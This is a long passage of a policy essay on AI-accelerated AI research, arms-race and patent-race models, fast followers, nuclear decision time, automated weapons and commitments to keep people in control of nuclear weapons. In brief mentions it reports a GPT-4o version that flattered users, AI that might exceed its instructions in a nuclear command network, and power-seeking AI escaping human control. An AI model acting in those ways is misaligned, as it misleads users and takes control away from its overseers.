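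This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, because METR could see results for models that Anthropic had not released. But it is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

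Mowshowitz writes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the acceleration is visible only when researchers include them. If so, a government that tracks only public releases will underestimate how fast the leading companies are moving.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

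### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company can double its pace of work without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the company adds no more researchers or computing power. For that to happen, each generation of models must improve the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave this roughly even odds in 2025, counting only improvements in software.

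Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

r × e × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. They set r at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The number k is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when better algorithms make training 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate k at 6.5. The number e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. With these values, e must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

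They make a rough estimate of e. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value even lower. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is growing.

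The result depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the same evidence would point to a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding with AI grew 100-fold in six months. Two of the researchers behind the calculation called it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

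*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly that research gets harder. Improvements compound only if this number is above 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without changing the number. The doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimates could therefore be a one-time gain that leads to no further acceleration.

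*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) addresses the related objection that AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest and may clear the lower branches very quickly, but leaves the rest for people to pick.

One experiment supports this objection. The Decoder describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. METR estimated that human experts would have achieved a gain of about 4 percent for the same money. But the contestants had already found many of the easy improvements, so the test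 is weak evidence of what agents can do with a new problem.

### From code to finished products

At Anthropic, the reported gains are smaller the further the measure is from writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimate that they are about four times as productive, and METR estimates that the pace of model improvement has about doubled. These figures cover different periods and are not strictly comparable, but Amdahl's law would predict a pattern like this.

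One cause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that people now have more code to review than they can handle. Some of the extra code may also be less useful. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate the effect on research from the eightfold figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A reader commented on his analysis that if programming used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half could not go any faster, writing code instantly could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase must mean that other work has sped up too, that code can replace some of it, or that engineers now produce code they would not have bothered to write before.

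Few companies elsewhere report any gain so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. A company that programs faster must still decide what to build, test the product and find people who want it.

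An armed force that buys software must then check the code for security, connect it to old equipment and train people to use it. Wartime pressure can shorten these steps, and drone units in Ukraine have reason to change their software quickly, but there is less reason to hurry in peacetime.

### What this means for weapons

The evidence that AI speeds up software development is strong, though estimates of the gain vary. This evidence applies most directly to cyber operations, the domain Scharre expects to adopt AI fastest. Even with AI, an attacker may have to learn how a particular network works and get access to it. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they must also install the fixes on every machine. Faster research could therefore favour the attacker for a time, even when both sides have equally good AI.

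A general AI-driven speed-up in developing missiles, satellites and nuclear forces is still a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics than in all abilities at once. They say early breakthroughs might come in computational chemistry and new materials. A better heat-resistant material could improve hypersonic missiles, for example, but engineers would still have to produce it in quantity and test it in flight. Evidence of a speed-up would be a weapon that entered service years sooner than comparable ones because AI had shortened its development.

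Experts disagree about how much warning governments would get. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Some participants thought extreme outcomes were possible, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

A country could surprise its rivals by using AI to improve military equipment it already has. Better image analysis could find more mobile missile launchers with the same satellites, and new guidance software could make existing drones harder to jam. Rivals could miss these improvements even if they counted every satellite and drone correctly.

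## Whether the front-runner must move faster to stay ahead

A country that fears such a surprise has a reason to want the best AI, and many American politicians conclude that the United States must also develop AI faster. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden companies with European-style rules. The argument for speed has four premises:

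1. The lead is valuable.
2. Rivals will keep advancing whatever the front-runner does.
3. Rivals will overtake a front-runner that slows down.
4. Falling behind is worse than the risks of moving fast.

The argument needs all of them. If rivals slow down when the front-runner does, for example, it can ease off and still stay ahead.

### What a lead is worth

Advocates of racing often assume that AI could give one country what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that this assumption hides several claims: that such an AI is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build the AI soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying would still be the best policy after other countries had reacted.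 Someone could accept the first three claims but reject the last, because China might respond with a similar project or even an attack.

Mateusz mainly doubts that the United States could get far enough ahead in time. It was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but in his view it failed to impose its will in any of the three. Iraq is a weak example, since the United States did overthrow the government there. But China, unlike these opponents, has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, even a very large lead would not let the United States dictate to China.

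A smaller lead would still improve a country's chances in a war and its position in negotiations, but losing a lead of this kind would not be a catastrophe. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI is worth having but is no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival or destroying its ability to do AI research. They discuss one possible exception, an AI that improves itself and so multiplies its owner's lead, but they expect its progress to slow and rivals to catch up once the rivals' own systems start improving themselves. Nobody yet knows whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself, so this exception remains the best reason to think a lead of a few months could matter enormously.

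### The arithmetic of a lead

If a rival is four months behind and both sides double their capability every four months, the front-runner is always twice as capable as the rival. If both doubled every month, the same four-month lead would make the front-runner sixteen times as capable.

Suppose the front-runner slows to doubling every six months while the rival continues as before. After a year, the front-runner has doubled twice and the rival three times, so the rival catches up and then moves ahead.

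A short slowdown reduces the lead much less. Each month at the slower pace shortens it by about ten days, so a front-runner that slowed down for half a year to test a model or fix its security would still be two months ahead.

The result also depends on how the rival makes progress, because a rival that relies on copying has less to copy when the front-runner slows down. The table assumes that the front-runner now doubles every six months.

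| How the rival advances | Rival's doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By its own research | 4 months | It passes the front-runner after 12 months |
| Partly by copying | 5 months | It passes the front-runner after 30 months |
| Only by copying, four months later | 6 months | It never passes, but the front-runner's advantage falls from 2 times to 1.6 times |

Copying also limits what the front-runner gains by speeding up. If the front-runner's capability doubled every three months and the rival's every four, the lead would grow from four months to eight within a year. Against a rival that copied everything four months later, the lead would stay at four months. The front-runner would be about 2.5 times as capable as the rival instead of twice as capable, but it would have no extra time to react if something went wrong.

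### Fast followers

A fast follower stays close behind by copying or adapting what the front-runner has shown to work. Arbel and Tokson argue that this is normal in AI because knowledge leaks. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but the release alone showed DeepSeek and others what to aim for. Nobody can say how much later DeepSeek's R1 would have come without o1, since researchers had long suspected that o1's approach would work.

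Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A spy could steal the model itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. A thief would still need enough computing power to run and adapt the stolen model.

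The research organisation Epoch AI has measured the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Since January 2026 the best open models have been an average of four months behind closed ones, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months, or 7 points.

These figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points more than GPT-5, but OpenAI released it more than eight months later, so the same difference in capability can represent very different amounts of time. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the gap nearly eight months, although some testers may have used outside hosting companies that ran the open models badly. Epoch AI's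 *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a test of understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

The lag of open models doesn't measure the gap between the United States and China. Many of the best open models are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but American companies publish open models too, and companies in either country may have better unreleased models. Followers would stay a steady few months behind if they copied the front-runner, but also if they did their own research at the same speed. The two explanations differ mainly in what would happen if the front-runner slowed down.

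Some leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that workers cannot easily write down. The part of an AI lead that comes from better chips should therefore outlast the part that comes from better algorithms. A government could protect the part that comes from chips by investing in chip production and power stations, without hurrying companies to release their next model.

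The premise that rivals will advance regardless also requires evidence about China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the United States. They warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. Public statements cannot rule out a secret programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, a front-runner that moves faster could draw China into a race it would not otherwise have joined.

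### When a small lead ends a race

Economists have long studied similar questions in patent races, where several firms pursue an invention and the first to succeed gets the exclusive rights. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can sometimes make every other firm drop out of the race.

If two firms can watch each other and the leader can match any increase in speed, the firm behind does better to quit at once, because it would pay for its research and still lose. The leader may never need to move faster, since its ability to do so is enough to make the other firm quit. It can then slow down because it no longer has a competitor.

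A front-runner can ease off only if the firm behind cannot leapfrog it. If the research has several stages, a lucky result at one of them can put the follower in front, so the follower has a reason to continue and the front-runner must keep working hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists a 1987 paper by Harris and Vickers among the studies of how falling behind discourages a competitor. When a discouraged follower reduces its effort, the front-runner can relax too, so such races are most intense when the competitors are close.

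AI fits the version with leapfrogging better, as Google's experience with the transformer shows. A company in second place can also earn a lot of money, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. A small lead is therefore unlikely to make rivals give up. Unlike a firm, a state that loses hope in one technology can turn to a different weapon or attack the front-runner.

### Speed at the expense of safety

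In a patent race the worst outcome is losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the possibility of a disaster in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which AI developers decide how much safety to give up for speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended their model to states that may not know how capable they or their rivals are. A state's performance in the race is:

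k = x − s

Here x is its research capability and s is its effort on safety, from 0 to 1. The winner puts the technology to use, which goes well with probability s. Otherwise a disaster harms everyone equally.

Suppose the state with the best performance always wins, as Armstrong and his co-authors assumed, and both states know each other's capability. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the rival is willing to make no safety effort at all. A front-runner with a capability advantage of 0.2 can then make a safety effort of only 0.2 without falling behind, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With an advantage of 0.6, the chance is 40 percent. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster, a front-runner with the same advantage of 0.6 can make the technology completely safe, because the rival would rather lose than win with a dangerous system.

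In this model, a large lead improves safety only if the front-runner uses it to be careful. Hostility between the competitors reduces safety, because each accepts more danger to avoid losing.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In their formula, an advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 percent chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Better information about a rival leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but to cut safety drastically if it reveals that they are nearly level. On balance, public information makes the race safer unless the race is very decisive. A government that keeps announcing that a rival is just behind may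 therefore encourage carelessness, even if the announcement is true.

### How far a race goes

Fudenberg and Koh ask when competitors would stop developing a technology. In their model, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each earns more if it is ahead, but developing the technology further risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The risk comes from development, not use, so it disappears once both have stopped.

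A company decides whether to continue by comparing how quickly its profits would grow if its rival stopped now with the yearly risk of disaster. Suppose two equal companies divide a market, and pulling ahead would raise either one's profits by 10 percent a year. The yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by two percentage points each year. If each company can see at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the end of the fifth year, when the risk reaches 10 percent a year. If they continue until then, the total chance of disaster is 22 percent, and neither gains anything because they advanced together and each still has half the market.

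The companies may stop earlier, but competition keeps them from stopping before the point at which one would stop if its rival had made no progress. With a standard formula for market shares, that point comes after about 3.4 years in this example, when the total risk is 11 percent.

Stopping works because a company knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to keep racing. If the rival would take too long to notice, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each company suspects too strongly that the other will never stop, even when stopping is sensible. Quicker detection usually helps, but with moderate trust it can make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

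Executives describe a similar problem. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The model leaves out copying and assumes the companies start level, so it cannot show what a front-runner with a four-month lead should do. But in the model only the more advanced company adds to the risk, so a front-runner that slows down reduces that risk unless its rival overtakes it.

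### Staying ahead in many domains

A front-runner in several domains also does not know where a challenger will concentrate. The Colonel Blotto game is a simple model of this problem. Two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and whoever sends more forces to a battlefield wins it.

Suppose a front-runner and a challenger compete in three domains, and the front-runner keeps its lead in any domain where it matches the challenger's forces. The challenger has 4 units and can put them all into any one domain. If the front-runner has no warning of which domain that will be, it needs 4 units in each, or 12 in all, three times the challenger's total. If it has enough warning and can move its units, it needs only 4. If it can move only some of them, it could keep 2 in each domain and 2 in reserve, for a total of 8.

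A front-runner can delay much of its effort if it will have warning of a rival's advance. For example, it can often wait to respond until satellites show a rival building missile silos. In AI and cyber operations it may have little or no warning, so it needs to have a strong force of researchers already in place. Staff are also hard to move between programmes, because engineers take much longer to learn a new field than a state takes to shift money.

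A front-runner could also accept some risk. With 8 units that cannot move, it could protect two domains fully and keep secret which one it had left open. A challenger that guessed would find the open domain one time in three. Even then, the challenger would lead only in that domain, because it would have put nothing into the other two. Whether the front-runner could accept this loss depends on what the domain is for. Because Britain depended on imported food, it could not have accepted losing its naval lead to Germany.

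### Why a front-runner need not match hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles are a good test of whether a leading power must respond to every rival programme. After reports in October 2021 that China had tested a hypersonic weapon, General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called the test close to a "Sputnik moment", and members of Congress demanded more money. Lee (2022), in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, argues that the fear of falling behind was misplaced.

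Lee asks what hypersonic missiles would do for each side. A fast missile that can evade defences is most useful to a state that wants to seize territory before anyone can respond. Russia could use such missiles against the air defences protecting the Baltic states, and China could use them against American aircraft carriers near Taiwan. A country defending territory that is already under attack has less need for surprise. It can use stealth aircraft or overwhelm the enemy's defences with many ordinary missiles. American hypersonic weapons would also add little to the credibility of US threats. Russian and Chinese missile defences are uneven and offer only limited protection against long-range missiles, and Lee expected stealth aircraft carrying existing missiles to get through them.

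The cost estimates she cited supported her case. They were $106 million for each Army missile and $89.6 million for each Navy missile, compared with a little over $1 million for a cruise missile. An Army missile would therefore cost roughly 100 times as much as a cruise missile. The later official estimate, 17 times the price of a Tomahawk, makes the difference smaller but still large.

Lee recommended better defences against short- and medium-range hypersonic missiles, along with efforts to stop the technology from spreading. Such defences would reduce the benefit of a surprise attack without threatening anyone's territory. Ukraine's interception of a Kinzhal in 2023 suggests that at least some of these weapons can be stopped. But interceptors are now scarce. Missile defence can also provoke a rival to build more missiles, although Lee's proposal avoids the long-range defences that most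 worry Russia and China.

Her argument is weaker if the United States would itself need to destroy well-defended targets in the first hours of a war over Taiwan. It also doesn't settle whether to match a rival in AI, because AI has many more uses than one type of missile. But it does show that a front-runner should ask what a weapon would add to its own strategy before trying to catch up. The Pentagon's request for about $38 billion shows that the United States chose to catch up anyway.

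### Could faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection with colleagues, that faster AI development could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could reason and plan across many subjects, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period, and AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or economic sanctions.

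Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see test results and roughly how much computing power their rivals use. She accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while others hide theirs.

Without that openness, faster progress makes outdated information about a rival more dangerous. Suppose a government's information is four months old. The rival's AI could be twice as capable as it appears if capability doubles every four months, and four times as capable if it doubles every two months.

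Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger. In 2025, he expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. This partly explains their disagreement, because a dangerous period lasting decades would be well worth shortening, but one lasting two years leaves little to gain from shortening it and almost no time to prepare.

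Brundage also has evidence that competition already makes companies less careful. Companies used to keep some models for many months before releasing them, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Better testing procedures could explain some of this, but probably not all of it, because known faults still reached the public. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

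Kreps is probably right that openness would help, and Fudenberg and Koh's model mostly supports that claim. But competition gives companies a reason to be secretive, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show. A government that wants the benefits Kreps describes should pursue openness directly, since speed alone would not provide it.

### Attacks on a growing lead

A lead can also provoke an attack. In 1914, German generals saw reason to fight soon because their rivals were about to overtake them. A country behind in AI might reason similarly if it expected the front-runner to become impossible to challenge.

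Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think states could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to dominance through AI, and so deter each other from trying. A state might begin with cyberattacks and strike the data centres if these failed.

Rendall and colleagues review the debate about whether anyone would carry out such threats. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Political leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so be less likely to start a war over it. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a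 rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, so visible success could put the front-runner in more danger.

Sabotage could matter even if it only delayed a project. If each successful cyberattack delayed the front-runner by two months, two attacks would eliminate a four-month lead. Better security might then protect the lead with fewer resources than faster research would.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers other ways to prevent attacks. A state can hide or reinforce its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rival, for example by sharing some of the technology. But hiding facilities makes rivals more suspicious, and threats of retaliation do little against covert sabotage if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. Sharing technology gives up part of the lead, though this may be worthwhile if the lead is what the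 rival fears.

### Losing the race or losing control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to AGI. A rival may overtake the leader, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. The first danger gives a country a reason to hurry, but hurrying makes the other two more likely, and losing control would also harm the country that won.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI would not necessarily escape human control, and surveys are weak evidence about technology that does not exist yet. But even a small chance matters if the harm could include human extinction.

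A careful front-runner has a good reason not to slow down, since a careless rival may then win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a larger lead allows more caution. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to make AI safe. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

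Whether falling behind is worse than the risks of speed depends on how much moving faster changes the chances of being overtaken and of causing a disaster, and on how bad each outcome would be. Few advocates of speed make this comparison explicit. Suppose moving faster reduces the chance that a rival overtakes from 50 percent to 20 percent but raises the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 10 percent. Because this removes 30 percentage points of the first risk and adds 8 of the second, speed is worthwhile only if being overtaken is more than about 27 percent as bad as the disaster.

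Nobody knows how the benefits of racing compare with the dangers. Superintelligence is the most dramatic reason to race, but *The Manhattan Trap* by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which Mateusz cites, argues that the assumptions that make it worth racing for also make the race dangerous. If the first country to build it could dominate everyone else, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded, and an AI that powerful would be disastrous if it escaped control. If AI is much less powerful than that, a race is less dangerous, but coming second would also do a country less harm.

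## Whether political leaders can decide fast enough

Political leaders can slow or speed up an arms race only if they see in time that they need to. In a crisis, they have minutes or days to decide, depending on the opponent's weapons. Lawmaking and oversight take months or years, mostly because of a government's own procedures. AI could make both crisis decisions and lawmaking harder, but the remedies differ. For example, a hotline between two presidents doesn't help a parliament write its first AI law.

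Decision time is the time leaders have between learning of a development and the last moment when a decision about it still matters. It can shrink because they learn of the development later or because that last moment comes sooner.

### The Cuban missile crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believed that war had begun, would have had less than an hour to talk the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

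Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". The president learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade on the evening of 22 October. If events had moved ten times as fast, he would have had about fifteen hours.

The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, the same events would simply end sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

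The thought experiment makes a convincing case that leaders would have little time to understand each new invention, but it is less convincing about crises. Faster research would not make existing ships sail faster, so a crisis fought with the technology of 1962 would still take about 13 days. A long crisis also leaves more time for accidents. The confrontation on Arkhipov's submarine took place on 27 October, the day before the 1962 crisis ended. Whether AI shortens a crisis depends on each side's weapons and warning systems.

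### Minutes to judge a warning

A nuclear missile takes thirty minutes to fly between continents or fourteen from a submarine, and leaders have only part of that time to decide how to respond. Sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to assess it, and any order has to reach the forces that will carry it out. If these steps take ten minutes, leaders have twenty minutes to decide during the longer flight and four during the shorter one, so roughly halving the flight time cuts the decision time by four fifths. AI could restore some of the lost time by analysing the sensor data faster.

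Leaders have far more time to decide if their nuclear forces can survive an attack. A government with submarines that will survive can find out what happened before it responds, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has to decide before the warheads arrive. Hiding nuclear forces better can therefore give leaders hours or days more to decide, while a faster computer adds minutes.

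The best-known false alarm came in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. His instructions required him to tell his superiors. According to Rodriguez, he decided the alarm was false because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and because he had a "funny feeling" about it.

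Scharre asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. There is no data on nuclear surprise attacks to train an AI on, and AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike their training data. But Petrov's one good decision does not show that people are reliable. A different officer might have passed the warning on, but his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war. The case mainly supports giving someone the authority and enough time to reject a machine's warning.

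Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. A system might recognise 99 percent of real preparations for an attack and give a false alarm on only 1 percent of other days. If a rival prepares to attack on one day in 10,000, only about 1 percent of the alarms will be genuine. A leader who assumed from the system's accuracy that an alarm was 99 percent likely to be genuine would greatly overestimate the danger.

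This problem becomes more serious if armed forces use AI to predict launches as well as detect them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in using sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop enemy missiles before they leave the ground, known as "left of launch". A prediction could give leaders hours or days instead of minutes. But a prediction is weaker evidence than a missile in flight, and it tempts leaders to strike first. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not cover such a strike if the attacker used non-nuclear weapons.

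In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a system called VRYAN to estimate how likely a surprise attack was, based on indicators such as the stocks in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Scharre says the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, judged its agents on how much information they collected, so the agents supplied the system with worthless reports.

Cyber operations can leave leaders less time to decide by making it unclear what has happened. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. US or Chinese leaders might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of the experts, notes that the AI might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen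 under someone else's control. But most cyberattacks do not force anyone to retaliate within minutes. The danger is greatest when an attack seems to be cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces, because they could lose the ability to respond if they wait.

### Why armed forces hand decisions to machines

When people have too little time to decide, armed forces are under pressure to delegate decisions to machines. Since at least the 1980s, air and missile defence systems have had automatic modes that a crew can switch on when missiles arrive too fast for people to respond to. Armed forces have rarely used these modes in combat, and even this narrow use carries risks. In 2003, American Patriot systems hit friendly forces in a couple of incidents.

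Delegating a decision to a machine can still be sensible. If a ship's crew would respond too late to 20 of every 100 incoming missiles and misjudge one, while a machine would never be late but would misjudge five, the machine would protect the ship better. With the same error rates, people would be the better choice for deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, because a single misjudgement could start a nuclear war, and a country whose forces can survive an attack loses much less by responding late.

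Competition makes it harder to keep people in charge, which is why Scharre fears an arms race in speed. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors relied on "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre compares the possible result to the stock market, where trading programs react to each other within milliseconds and sometimes cause a "flash crash". In a "flash war", automated forces would escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

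He expects a change on this scale to take decades. Senior American officers want people to stay involved in decisions to use force, although US policy does not require it. But he made that prediction in October 2025, and the Pentagon has since announced its Autonomous Warfare Command, so the change could come sooner.

The case for greater military speed is mostly about preparing faster. The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that a lead of a few months in AI models means little to an armed force that needs years to put a model to use. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told the site that a three-month lead can disappear quickly if the other side is better at turning AI into "operational tempo". This is a good reason to buy, test and learn to use AI faster, but it doesn't show that a machine should choose when to fire. Estes lists human accountability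 among battlefield AI's needs.

Stock exchanges limit flash crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. The written summary of Scharre's interview calls circuit breakers vital for autonomous weapons too, but in the interview he says war has no good equivalent. Nobody has the authority to stop two armies the way an exchange can stop all its traders at once.

States could still build partial substitutes, such as drones that stop after a set time unless a commander renews the order. Sisson proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Any such limit puts a state at risk if the enemy keeps going during the pause. That risk is high when missiles are already approaching a ship and much lower when a state is considering an attack of its own, so limits on attacks are more promising than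 limits on defenses.

### Promises to keep people in charge

Governments have made more commitments about AI in nuclear weapons than about its other military uses. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call this a valuable first step. The commitment restricts the United States little for now. Scharre and Depp note that nuclear operations are currently a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

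In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. No nuclear weapon state supported it, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

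These votes do not prove that any government wants a machine to launch its missiles. The resolution covers whole command systems, not just the decision to launch, and the United States objects to UN involvement in AI in general. The US delegation said the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI when it explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with this outlook.

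The resolution, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In October 2026, an Indian delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

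By the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd, 2026).

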